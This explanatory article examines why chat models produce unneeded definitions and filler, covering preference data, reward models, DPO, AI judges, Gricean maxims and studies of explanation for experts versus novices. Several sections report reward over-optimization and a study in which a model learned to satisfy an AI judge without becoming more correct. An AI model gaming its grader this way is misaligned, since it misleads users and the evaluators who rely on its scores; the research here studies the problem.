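# Verbosity in language models: unneeded definitions, filler, and why graders reward them

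## How chat answers are trained and graded

When OpenAI (2022) launched ChatGPT in November, it said the model was "often excessively verbose" and overused certain phrases, such as the reminder that it was a language model from OpenAI. The company attributed this partly to the trainers whose judgments shaped the model, who preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. It also blamed over-optimization, which happens when training pushes too hard on an imperfect measure of quality.

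A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, which does not by itself produce helpful replies. Developers then train it further by having a grader score its answers and adjusting the model towards whatever scores well. If the grader rewards padding, such as a restated question or a stock caveat, the model learns to pad.

### From a rater's choice to a score

OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the same methods as its earlier model InstructGPT, changing only some details of how it collected the data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes those methods. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. Then, for each of some 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. Each ranking produced between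 six and 36 comparisons of two answers, which are called preference data.

Raters find it easier to compare answers than to score them. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that in early experiments, people could not make fine distinctions consistently when giving an absolute number, and that comparisons were almost as useful. Comparisons are still noisy. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The records also don't show why a rater chose an answer, so choosing it because it is correct produces the same record as choosing it because it looks thorough.

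Training needs scores for far more answers than people can read, so a reward model takes the raters' place. This is a language model with its final layer replaced, so that it reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. The usual way to connect such scores with raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as

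$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. The right-hand side is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The gap is 1, and the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. A gap of 2 would give 88%, and equal scores give 50%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would lead to the same 73%.

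Training adjusts the reward model's scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices. The training penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, so a less probable choice changes the scores more. Some versions also allow for careless raters. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), which describes Bradley-Terry as standard in this kind of training, divides the gap between the two scores by a noise term. With a noise term of 2, the 73% in the example falls to 62%.

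The reward model's single score reflects everything that sways raters. If raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, the scores that best fit their choices put the longer answer 0.41 points ahead. The reward model cannot separate those points from points for accuracy.

Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared three public preference datasets in *Rufus-Air*, a training recipe from Amazon, and found that chosen answers were longer on average than rejected ones in all three. The difference was small in two of them, but in the third, Arena Human Preference, chosen answers averaged 1,055 tokens and rejected ones 624. These averages show that a reward model could predict many of the choices from length alone. They don't show that the raters were biased, since a longer answer may win because it contains more.

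### Training on the score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the step that changes the chat model itself. The chat model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the chat model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues ran this loop for 256,000 rounds. They also subtracted from the score a penalty that grows as the chat model moves away from its starting point, because a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data.

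*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the model this procedure would produce if it ran to its ideal end. Each answer's probability would be its starting probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's score and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Ouyang and colleagues set $\beta$ at 0.02. At that value, a lead of 0.41 points would multiply the longer answer's odds against the shorter one by more than 600 million. Real training stops well short of this end point but moves in the same direction, so raters who lean only slightly towards length can produce a model that nearly always writes at length.

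Direct preference optimization (DPO), proposed by Rafailov and colleagues, needs no separate reward model. The ideal model's probabilities depend on the scores, so the scores can be worked out from the probabilities. DPO therefore puts the chat model's own probabilities into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains on the pairs directly, raising the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one. It uses the same preference data, so a bias towards longer answers in that data still reaches the model.

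A third technique, best-of-n, needs no further training of the chat model. The system generates n answers to a prompt, scores them with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. If the answers are equally good and the reward model gives longer answers higher scores, best-of-n returns the longest.

Each of these methods can optimize too far. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this for RLHF and best-of-n, using a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its scores, then selected or trained for answers that the smaller models scored highly. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score, which stood for true quality, rose at first and later fell. For best-of-n, true quality followed $d(a - bd)$, where $d$ measures how far the answers have moved from the original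 model's and $a$ and $b$ are constants. Quality peaks at $d = a/(2b)$, and further selection beyond that makes the answers worse. Gao and colleagues treat this as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* explains that an over-optimized model has improved at earning the reward model's score, on new prompts as well as old ones, but the score no longer matches what users want. This differs from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. The lecture lists verbose, confident-sounding answers as a symptom of over-optimization.

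More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues found that the possible gain in true quality grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, provided that the chat model can also move further from its starting point. By that rule, doubling the gain possible with 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion comparisons. In their experiments, as in Gao and colleagues' study, the simulated rater was right by definition. More comparisons can make a reward model match its raters more closely but can't correct the raters' own preference for padding, so it makes sense to keep OpenAI's two causes apart.

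### AI judges and win rates

Human comparisons are expensive, so language models now often make them instead. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the common methods. An AI judge may score one answer, say from 1 to 10, or pick the better of two, sometimes with the option of a tie. Studies it reviews found that AI judges agreed with people more closely when comparing pairs than when giving scores. The verdicts can serve as preference data or as a direct reward in training, and they can also be used to rank finished models.

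RLHF is no longer the only source of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes it from rewards for answers that software can check, mostly in mathematics and coding, and from rewards based on rubrics. With a rubric, an AI judge scores the answer on each criterion in a written list, and a weighted sum of those scores becomes the reward. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, still call RLHF the dominant method for fitting models to human preferences, and they present rubrics as a way to make the reward easier to inspect. Whether a rubric rewards padding depends on its criteria. If it rewards coverage and has no criterion for concision, an extra paragraph doesn't lower the score and may raise it.

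Chang and colleagues' eight-stage recipe combines these sources. RLHF comes last because a learned reward is especially easy to game, and starting late limits the model's exposure to it. They included RLHF partly because answers had grown longer during earlier training without becoming correspondingly more useful.

Developers usually report the outcome of such training as a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a grader prefers one model's answer to another's. With no ties, a win rate of 50% means the grader preferred each model equally often. The figure depends on both the opponent and the grader. Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. Chang and colleagues used an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, to compare their model's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model on a set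 of hard prompts, and their final stage raised the win rate from 83% to 89%. Like a single comparison, a win rate doesn't show why the grader preferred an answer.

### How a grader's flaw reaches the model, and how a test can miss it

Raters may prefer longer answers, as OpenAI reported of its trainers, and the reward model may add a further bias towards length. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), a study of summaries of Reddit posts, gives early evidence of the second effect. The researchers asked people to improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether graders preferred the improved versions. When the edit made the summary shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model did so only 62.6% of the time. The reward model had a stronger bias towards length than people did, so training a model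 to raise its score would also have favoured longer summaries. OpenAI's launch post cites this study and Gao and colleagues' paper beside its remark on verbosity.

Raters may still reward verbosity when they have good written instructions. Ouyang and colleagues told the raters in their final evaluations that being helpful includes avoiding "overly long or rambling answers" and not repeating the question. But raters work quickly and take shortcuts. In an earlier study, Ziegler and colleagues asked raters to mark down inaccurate summaries but gave no instruction about copying. The trained models mostly copied whole sentences from the source text, and raters preferred the results even to summaries that people had written. Some raters seem to have used copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

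That last comparison shows how an evaluation can hide a flaw. Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to test a model with the same group of raters who trained it. A good result shows that the model has fitted the raters' judgments, but not whether those judgments capture what people care about. For example, raters who mistake length for thoroughness would train a model to write more and then prefer it to its predecessor, so the padding would raise its win rate.

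Catching this requires a check that does not depend on the grader's taste. When Stiennon and colleagues adjusted for length, people's preference for their model's summaries over the human-written ones fell by about 5%, to roughly 65%, so most of the advantage remained. But the adjustment cannot separate padding from useful coverage, because a longer summary may include more of the original post.

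Graders can be checked much more precisely on problems with known answers. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes a small language model trained on school mathematics problems to satisfy an AI judge that had no answer key. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of answers that were actually correct stayed at about 20%. Judges from two other model families also accepted a larger share of the wrong answers after the training, one rising from 48% to 57% and the other from 76% to 92%. The gap was visible only because the problems have known solutions. No answer key records whether a reader needed a given sentence, so a bias toward padding is harder to detect when the graders used for training and testing share it.

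## What makes part of an answer unnecessary

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher H. P. Grice described conversation as a joint activity with a shared purpose, and set out maxims that people normally expect one another to follow. Under the maxim of quantity, a speaker should give as much information as the current purpose of the exchange requires, and no more. Grice compared this to mending a car, where someone who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six.

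Grice was less sure of the second half, the rule against saying too much. He called it "disputable" because saying too much might only waste time. One possible reply, he suggested, is that extra information can raise side issues, and hearers may look for a point in it when there is none. But he also suspected that a separate maxim, "Be relevant", already had the same effect.

Grice's maxims of quantity concern what a speaker says, while wordiness falls under his maxims of manner, which concern how the speaker says it and include being brief. In his example, a reviewer writes that a singer "produced a series of sounds that corresponded closely with the score" of a song, instead of writing that she sang it. Both versions report the same event, but readers of the longer one will infer that the singing was bad. A chat answer can have either fault, by including information readers don't need or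 by using too many words for information they do need.

*Not What, But How* (2026) uses the maxims to audit chatbot replies. It defines quantity as adequate information without unnecessary details or omissions, and places brevity under manner. It also distinguishes the maxims, which set standards a reply can fail to meet, from descriptive measures such as length.

### The deletion test

An answer is verbose when it contains padding, which is text that a writer could remove without loss to the intended reader. One way to test a sentence is to remove it and ask whether that reader could still understand the answer, trust it and act on it. If so, and if the reader has lost nothing else of value, the sentence was padding. Strunk similarly wrote in *The Elements of Style* that a paragraph should have no unnecessary sentences for the same reason that a machine should have no unnecessary parts.

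The minimal sufficient answer is the shortest answer that is still correct, clear and complete for the person asking. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same definition in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, but with "a typical user" in place of the person asking. A good answer may be longer than this minimum, because additions that save the reader time or prevent a later mistake are not padding.

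In this invented example, an experienced database administrator who is new to PostgreSQL asks how to add an index on the customer column of an orders table without blocking writes (changes to the table's data). The table below classifies each of the reply's eight sentences. A sentence is "needed" if the reader could not understand, trust or act on the answer without it, "useful" if the reader could manage without it but would lose something, and "removable" if the reader would lose nothing. The last column gives the marks for a beginner who asks the same question, a shop owner whose web developer recommended the index and who will type the command by hand.

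| Sentence in the invented reply | Administrator | Beginner |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Adding an index without blocking writes is a common task. | removable | removable |
| 2. An index is a structure that lets the database find rows without reading the whole table. | removable | needed |
| 3. Run `CREATE INDEX CONCURRENTLY ON orders (customer_id);` | needed | needed |
| 4. The table still accepts writes while the index builds. | removable | useful |
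| 5. You can't run this command inside a transaction block. | needed | removable |
| 6. If the build fails or you cancel it, drop the invalid index it leaves behind. | useful | needed |
| 7. Every database is different, so plan your indexes carefully. | removable | removable |
| 8. In summary, this command adds an index without blocking writes. | removable | removable |

The administrator doesn't need five of the eight sentences. Sentence 2 defines a term that any administrator knows, and sentence 4 repeats a condition from the question. Sentence 5 is necessary because this administrator's scripts put every change inside a transaction block (a group of commands that succeed or fail together), where the new command would stop with an error. Sentence 6 is useful, though an experienced person would probably find the leftover index anyway. The minimal sufficient answer is therefore sentences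 3 and 5.

The reply is the same for the beginner, but four of the marks change. Sentence 2 becomes necessary because it explains what the command is for, and sentence 4 because it tells the owner that the shop can keep taking orders. Sentence 5 becomes removable because someone typing this one command at a prompt won't normally be inside a transaction block, and the unfamiliar term would only confuse them. Sentence 6 becomes necessary because a beginner may well cancel a slow build without realizing that it leaves anything behind.

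The reply also never explains how to drop an index, which the beginner needs to know. The deletion test can't reveal this omission because it applies only to text already in the reply. Omissions fall under the first half of Grice's maxim.

An editor has to repeat the test after each cut. Sentences 4 and 8 make the same point, so the beginner needs only one of them, but it could be either. Wordiness can also be spread so evenly that no whole sentence can be cut. Strunk gives part of the plot of *Macbeth* in six short sentences totalling 51 words, then combines them into one sentence of 26. Most of the six contain a fact necessary to the story, so an editor has to test words and phrasing as well as sentences.

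*Rubrik's Cube* (2025), a study of how to evaluate explanations, adopts three categories of unnecessary sentences that Kabir and colleagues developed for ChatGPT's answers. Redundant sentences repeat the question or another part of the answer, irrelevant ones fall outside the question's scope, and excess ones give information that the reader doesn't need in order to understand the answer. In the administrator's reply, sentence 8 is redundant, sentence 7 is arguably irrelevant and sentence 2 is excess. A grader can often spot repetition from the question and answer alone, but needs to know something about the reader to identify excess. The excess category is also stricter than the deletion test because it includes sentence 6, which the administrator would be glad to have but doesn't need in order to understand the answer.

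### Length, detail, vagueness and difficult wording

An answer of any length is verbose if it contains something its reader doesn't need. *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (2025) tests small language models on pairs of replies, one of which breaks one of Grice's maxims of conversation. Asked for a favourite fruit, one speaker replies "Watermelon which is a fruit" and another "Watermelon which is juicy". The replies are almost equally long, but "which is a fruit" repeats what the question already contained.

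Length is also a poor guide to whether a message works. In *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026), a "builder" model had to make the right move based on another model's messages. The correlation between message length and the builder's success was small for every pairing, and the shortest messages were not reliably worse than longer ones. The effect was slightly stronger for GPT-4.1 mini than for the newer GPT-5.4 mini. The listeners were models, so the result may not apply to people, but it fits the point that a message can say too little without being short. A grading rubric in *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) includes a similar warning: "A short response that says little is empty, not concise." It gives its top marks for concision to answers of any length in which every sentence contributes.

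Detail is a fault only when the reader has no use for it. Strunk's rule against needless words allows detail as long as writers "make every word tell". The October version of OpenAI's (2025) Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives the example of a user who asks for every week between two dates about five months apart. The right answer is the full list, and giving only the number of weeks is a violation.

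Vague text gives the reader too little information, whatever its length. Strunk contrasts "A period of unfavorable weather set in" with "It rained every day for a week". Both have seven words, but the reader learns what happened only from the second. Studies of verbosity sometimes count vague answers as verbose. In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) gave models questions whose correct answers were at most three words long and asked for a single phrase if possible. They counted any reply of more than three tokens as verbose. When the question was the size of a dataset and the correct answer was 3029, one model replied "It is very large". That reply counted as verbose, but its main fault is omitting the number.

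Difficult wording is another problem, and Grice gave it a separate maxim, to avoid obscurity. Sentence 5 in the database example is short, but a beginner would not understand it. Explaining "transaction block" would make the sentence clearer but longer, so fixing difficult wording usually means adding words, the opposite of fixing verbosity.

### Two meanings of "adds no information"

Zhang and colleagues define a response as verbose if and only if a shorter one could keep the same meaning. This definition doesn't mention the reader, which makes it convenient for measurement because nobody has to find out who is asking or what they know. *ConCISE* (2025) applies a similar idea. It has a language model summarize an answer and remove words from it, then penalizes the original for redundancy.

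Compression of this kind is closely related to the statistical sense of information. If a word has probability $p$ given the text before it, it carries $-\log_2 p$ bits. A word that the preceding text makes certain has probability 1 and carries no bits, so a writer could leave it out and a good enough predictor could restore it. In the practical sense, text is informative if it changes something for the reader, such as their beliefs, their confidence or what they do next.

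The two senses often agree. The closing summary in the database reply is easy to predict from the preceding sentences and changes nothing for the administrator. But the two senses can also differ widely. Suppose a patient asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely. The answer carries one bit and may prevent an injury. A random 20-digit number added at the end would carry about 66 bits but would not help the patient.

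This is why a definition based on compression can miss padding. A summary that kept the full meaning of the database reply would have to keep the definition of an index, since the other sentences don't supply it, even though the administrator would gain nothing from it. Borisov and colleagues similarly object that ConCISE takes the original answer as its reference and so doesn't compare it with what the task requires.

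Predictable text can also be useful. Walker (1992), in *Redundancy in Collaborative Dialogue*, studied calls to a radio programme about personal finance. In one call, a man asks whether his mother's income from a certificate of deposit means he can't claim her as a tax dependent. The host says it does. The caller repeats "it does", and the host confirms it again in different words. The last two remarks add no new facts, but they show that the caller heard the answer and that both men understood it the same way.

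### Hard cases for the definition

A true fact can be padding if nobody asked for it. OpenAI's example of a bad answer to "What is the capital of France?" included remarks on French cuisine, art and architecture. In another example, a user asked for type annotations in code that also contained a likely bug. OpenAI wanted the model to point out the bug if the user was chatting with it. But if the request called for only the modified code, which suggested that software would process the output, the model was to return the code without fixing the bug or commenting on it. The user had not asked about the bug in either case, but the warning was useful only if someone would read it and act on it.

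Safety warnings are harder to judge because the writer usually doesn't know which reader is asking. Suppose 100 people ask how to clean a bathroom, and 99 of them already know not to mix bleach with ammonia. If the warning takes three seconds to read, those 99 readers lose about five minutes in total, which is worth it to protect the other one from toxic gas. The warning is padding for most readers, but a writer who can't tell them apart should still include it. This reasoning supports only warnings that name a particular danger and let the reader avoid it. It doesn't support disclaimers like OpenAI's example of what to avoid, a statement that writing efficient code for graphics chips is complex and requires a lot of study.

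Repetition can help people remember and reason. Walker's later paper, *The Effect of Resource Limits and Task Complexity on Collaborative Planning*, calls an utterance redundant if an earlier one already stated, entailed, presupposed or implied its content. About 12% of the utterances in the radio calls met that definition. Walker argues that a rule against telling people what they already know unrealistically assumes, among other things, that listeners can keep everything they know in mind and draw every conclusion that follows from it. For example, if someone suggests a street to a colleague and adds that it is shorter, the colleague may already know this but not be thinking about it.

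Walker then simulated pairs of agents planning how to furnish a two-room house, and varied how much each could remember. When a single mistake would ruin the plan, restating the consequences of each step helped agents with medium or large memories. On an easier task that tolerated mistakes, it hurt agents with small memories, because the repeated material displaced more useful information. Repetition can therefore take a reader's attention from more useful parts of an answer. It also serves fewer purposes in writing than in speech, since readers can look back and don't have to show that they heard. Repeating a critical dose at the end of long instructions may pass the deletion test, but summarizing a three-sentence answer rarely will.

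If the test's only criteria were understanding, trust and action, courtesies would count as unnecessary. Grice treated politeness separately from his maxims of conversation, but he admitted that he had defined the purpose of talk too narrowly, as the effective exchange of information. When someone writes that they are still struggling a year after their father's death, comforting them is part of the purpose, so an answer without condolence would be worse. The test therefore also includes anything else of value that the reader would lose. This doesn't justify opening with "Sure!" when a developer has asked for only a block of code, which OpenAI listed as a violation.

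Reasoning lets the reader check an answer, so the amount to show depends on how much reason the reader has to doubt the answer. OpenAI's guidance accepted a bare statement that Paris is the capital of France, but faulted a bare estimate of 100 piano tuners in Chicago for "missing explanation". The reader needs to see the assumptions behind that estimate to use it with confidence. But too much support can make the reader trust an answer less. Grice imagined a speaker who is asked whether something is true, volunteers that it is certain, and then lists the evidence. The hearer may wonder whether the speaker is really so sure, or conclude that the matter is controversial.

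### Can any length be right for everyone?

Readers differ in what they know and want, so they can need different sentences from the same reply, as the database example shows. A critic could conclude that verbosity is only a matter of taste. Practical guidance also has competing aims. OpenAI told its models to be thorough and educational, but also to avoid redundant text because it wastes users' time and developers' money. Borisov and colleagues revised or dropped questions when reviewers kept disagreeing about the minimal sufficient answer, so the remaining questions are unusually easy to agree on a standard answer for.

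The objection rules out a universal word limit, and it means a grader who knows nothing about the reader can't always tell padding from help. But it doesn't make every judgment arbitrary, because people who know the reader and the purpose can give reasons for keeping or cutting each sentence, as with the administrator's transaction block. Some text is also unnecessary for every likely reader. Neither the expert nor the beginner needed sentences 1, 7 and 8, so a grader could have marked them down without knowing which of the two had asked.

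Between those clear cases, a writer has to guess whether the reader needs a detail. Grice wrote that information, "like money," is often given without the giver's knowing how the recipient will use it. He suggested including a detail if it would probably let the hearer answer a considerable variety of further questions, and otherwise not presuming that it belongs. In a chat, the reader can also ask for more, so leaving out a definition or some background is less risky. It is riskier to leave out something the reader wouldn't know to ask about, such as the invalid index that a cancelled build leaves behind.

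## Definitions and technical terms the reader did not need

Chat answers sometimes contain unneeded definitions, which explain terms the reader already knows, as when a cardiologist reads "hypertension, also called high blood pressure". This fault is easy to confuse with two others, and an answer about a blood-pressure drug can contain all three. Needless jargon is a technical term used where plain words would do, as when a patient reads "orthostatic hypotension may occur" instead of "you may feel dizzy when you stand up". A missing definition leaves the reader without the meaning of a term they need. For example, the patient might read "call the clinic if your eGFR falls below 30" and not know that eGFR measures kidney function. Plain words can't replace that term, because the patient has to find it on a blood test report.

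Only the unneeded definition is padding by the deletion test, and a rule that fixes one fault can cause another. If a model must define every technical term, the patient learns what eGFR means, but the cardiologist has to read a definition of hypertension. The patient also gets "orthostatic hypotension, a fall in blood pressure on standing", which explains a term the answer could have left out. A rule against definitions helps the cardiologist but not the patient. A rule to use only plain words improves the dizziness warning, but the patient then doesn't know which figure to look for on the report. The cardiologist also can't tell whether the warning refers to orthostatic hypotension, since people feel dizzy on standing for other reasons. It makes sense to ask whether the reader needs a term before asking whether they need it defined.

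### How explanations for novices affect experts

Readers can skip an explanation they don't need, but experiments on teaching suggest that it can still hinder their learning. Help that improves novices' learning can do nothing for people who know the subject, or make their results worse. Psychologists call this the "expertise reversal effect". One likely cause is the redundancy effect, which Chandler and Sweller described in 1991. People who receive information they don't need may still have to process it, which leaves less attention for the rest.

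In *Expertise reversal effect in using explanatory notes for readers of Shakespearean text*, Oksa, Kalyuga and Chandler (2009) gave readers the 22-line speech Othello makes before killing Desdemona. Half got the verse alone, and half got it with a modern English explanation under each line. Everyone had seven minutes to read, then rated the text's difficulty and answered seven questions about details and three about the whole speech. The first experiment tested 20 Sydney school students who didn't know the play, and the second tested 22 actors, directors, teachers and academics who worked with it.

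| Readers | Text | Details (out of 10) | Whole speech (out of 12) | Difficulty (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | with notes | 5.5 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| Students | verse alone | 3.2 | 3.4 | 5.4 |
| Experts | with notes | 6.0 | 4.9 | 6.6 |
| Experts | verse alone | 8.4 | 9.6 | 1.7 |

On every measure, the notes helped the students and hurt the experts. On the whole speech, experts who read the notes scored slightly below students who read them. Seven of the 11 experts who read the notes described checking them against their own understanding of the text, and seven said the notes interrupted their reading. Only one found that the notes added to his understanding.

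The two groups of experts differed by nearly three standard deviations on the whole-speech questions, which is unusually large. Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* reports much smaller averages from a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, which combined 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. People with little prior knowledge learned about 0.5 standard deviations more with a lot of support than with little, and people with more knowledge learned about 0.43 more with little support. The effect was weaker in languages and the humanities. The Shakespeare notes may have done more harm than most because they followed every line, in a layout meant to discourage skipping. They also offered one interpretation of a text about which experts have opinions, and experts have less reason to dispute a dictionary definition.

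Studies of vocabulary definitions more closely match the problem in chat answers. Oksa and colleagues describe experiments from the late 1990s in which Yeung and colleagues placed definitions beside difficult words, for readers ranging from primary school pupils to adults. The definitions helped less knowledgeable readers and hindered more knowledgeable ones. In experiments by Kalyuga and colleagues, explanations alongside technical diagrams helped trade apprentices as beginners, but after the apprentices had trained intensively, those who saw only the diagrams did better. A chat user might similarly stop needing a definition during one long conversation.

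*Rethinking pre-training* applies the same reasoning to teaching key concepts before the main material, which helps novices but may be redundant for experts. The nearest equivalent in a chat answer is an opening paragraph of definitions. *Two types of redundancy in multimedia learning*, a literature review, also finds that redundant content tends to help novices and impede people who know more. It adds that redundancy seems more likely to help when information comes through different senses, such as narration over an animation, but a written answer lacks that advantage.

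Those studies used fixed materials, while chat users can ask questions. Wittwer, Nückles and Renkl (2007), in *Is underestimation less detrimental than overestimation?*, tested a situation much more like chat. They had 45 pairs, each made up of a computer expert and a layperson with moderate knowledge, discuss internet technology in writing. Some experts received an accurate description of their partner's knowledge, and others received one that overstated or understated it. The experts adapted their explanations to the description, and the laypeople learned less when the description was wrong in either direction.

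Laypeople whose partners overestimated their knowledge asked more questions that showed confusion, while those whose partners underestimated it mainly asked for information the explanations had left out. Being able to ask questions therefore didn't fully make up for an explanation at the wrong level. The underestimated group's questions also suggest that these omissions caused part of the harm, which cutting definitions would not have fixed.

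These experiments show that unneeded explanation can reduce understanding as well as waste time. None of them used chatbot answers, so they don't show how often this happens in chat. Chat users can skim past a definition, and many want a fact or a piece of code rather than a lesson.

### Needlessly long words

Oppenheimer (2005), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, asked 110 Stanford students whether they had ever used complicated language to make an essay seem more valid or intelligent, and 86.4% said yes. Oppenheimer then ran five experiments to test whether complicated language has that effect.

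In Oppenheimer's first experiment, 71 students each read an extract from an application for graduate study. They said whether they would admit the applicant and how confident they were, which gave a score from −7 to 7. The original extracts averaged 0.67. Versions in which Oppenheimer had replaced nearly every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in a thesaurus averaged −2.1.

Swapping words by rule can produce clumsy sentences, so the next two experiments used other methods. Students read one of two published translations of a passage by Descartes and rated the author's intelligence out of seven. Those who read the simpler translation rated him 0.9 points higher when they knew the author was Descartes, and 0.7 higher when they didn't. Oppenheimer also used a thesaurus to shorten the long words in a sociology dissertation abstract, and the author's rating rose from 4.26 to 4.80.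 If mechanical swapping had lowered the ratings in the first experiment, it should have lowered this one too.

The effort of reading seems to explain part of the effect. Printing a good essay in a hard-to-read font lowered the author's rating from 4.50 to 4.04. But when low toner made the text faint, the rating rose from 4.0 to 5.0. Oppenheimer argues that readers could see why the page was hard to read and overcorrected for the difficulty.

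The samples were small, ranging from 27 to 85 students, and the Descartes and font results are significant at the 5% level only on a one-sided test. The experiments also measured readers' impressions of human writers, not how well they understood the text, and people may judge a chatbot differently. Technical terms may also differ from long words in general. Oppenheimer suggests that experts would find their own field's jargon easier to read than novices would, and might take its absence as a sign of an outsider. The results still give a reason to doubt that jargon reliably impresses human raters, even if reward models sometimes favour it.

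### Why a model defines too much

A chat model often has a question and little else to show who is asking. It needs a default level of explanation, and the same default has to serve beginners and specialists. Whether to define a term then depends on a comparison of costs. A definition is worth including if

$$pC > R$$

where $p$ is the chance that the reader lacks the term, $C$ is the cost of the confusion that follows if they do, and $R$ is the cost of reading the definition. If the answer includes the definition, every reader pays $R$. If it doesn't, only those who lack the term pay $C$.

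The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose a 16-word definition takes four seconds to read, and a reader who doesn't know the term loses 60 seconds looking it up. The last row changes only the time lost to confusion, raising it to an hour.

| Reader | Chance of lacking the term | Expected cost without the definition | Cost of reading it | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone from a mixed audience | 30% | 18 seconds | 4 seconds | define |
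| A known expert | 1% | 0.6 seconds | 4 seconds | leave out |
| A known expert, when a mistake costs an hour | 1% | 36 seconds | 4 seconds | define |

If confusion takes a reader 60 seconds to resolve, a four-second definition saves time overall when more than one reader in 15 needs it. As with the bleach warning, the definition is worth including for the mixed audience even though 70% of them don't need it. If the model could identify the other 30% and define the term only for them, the average reading time would fall from four seconds to 1.2. That saves less than three seconds per reader, while defining the term for everyone already saves 14 compared with leaving it out. A developer who has to choose one default will therefore lean towards defining. But for a reader known to be an expert, six such definitions would take 24 seconds to read and save an expected 3.6.

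Other assumptions move the break-even point. If the reader can ask the chatbot what a word means, confusion might last only 20 seconds, and the definition is worthwhile only if more than one reader in five needs it. If a definition distracts experts, as the Shakespeare notes did, $R$ is higher than the reading time alone. A shorter definition lowers $R$. The four words "a kidney function measure" after eGFR take about a second to read, so they are worth including if more than one reader in 60 needs them.

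Technical terms that look like everyday words can be riskier than unfamiliar ones, because the reader won't know to ask what they mean. Someone who reads that a drug had a "significant" effect may think the effect was large, but a statistician means that chance alone would rarely produce such a result.

Training may push a model to define more terms than this calculation supports, because the person who grades an answer is often not the person who asked. A contractor comparing answers to a specialist's question may need a definition that the specialist doesn't, and may reasonably prefer the answer that includes it. This makes $p$ too high, because it reflects what the contractor doesn't know instead of what the specialist doesn't know. An AI judge loses no working time by reading a definition, so its verdict may give $R$ too little weight. This is an inference from how developers collect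 grades, not an experimental result.

Human advisers can over-explain even face to face. Wittwer and colleagues cite a 1981 study of computer support services, in which experts often paraphrased the same content several times without noticing that the layperson had already understood it.

### Whether models can tell who is asking

There is little direct evidence on unneeded definitions in chat answers. The closest studies examine whether an answer's overall level suits the reader, and one large study suggests that chatbots assume too much expertise more often than too little. *Speaking the Right Language* (Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to classify 25,033 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from June 2024. GPT-4 Turbo estimated each user's expertise from the user's messages and the expertise Copilot assumed from its replies. The replies assumed too much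 in 57.4% of conversations and too little in 4.2%.

Those figures suggest that missing definitions may be a bigger problem than unneeded ones. But the study didn't count definitions, and an expert-level reply can still define a word that the user knows. The conversations are also more than two years older than current models. Estimated satisfaction was lower when replies assumed too little, although the mismatch explained only 3% of the variation. The correlation was small for complex tasks (−0.15) and close to zero for simple ones (0.02). The satisfaction scores were a model's estimates, not users' ratings, and the study can't show that the mismatch caused the dissatisfaction.

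The wording of a question can also be a misleading guide to the asker's expertise. *ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026) collected 1,270 questions on chemistry, computer science and business from 40 people, mostly university students, who rated their own expertise on each question. One self-rated expert asked for everything the chatbot knew about two methods of scheduling computer tasks. A model judging by the wording alone classed this person as a novice, because asking for "everything" looked like a beginner's request. If GPT-4 Turbo made similar mistakes with Copilot users, Palta and colleagues' figure of 57.4% is too high.

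ExPerT estimates a user's expertise from typing rhythm as well as wording, since experts typed technical terms faster and more evenly than beginners. Its estimates missed the self-ratings by an average of 0.40 levels on a five-level scale, compared with 0.49 from wording alone. Park and colleagues report that this error is 65.7% lower than that of the best earlier method they tested, which missed by 1.16 levels. But that method did worse than guessing "novice" every time, which would have missed by only about 0.95 levels because just over half the questions came from self-rated novices. ExPerT also had ten example questions from the same person, with that person's own ratings. It did worse when the examples came from other people, as they would have to for a new user.

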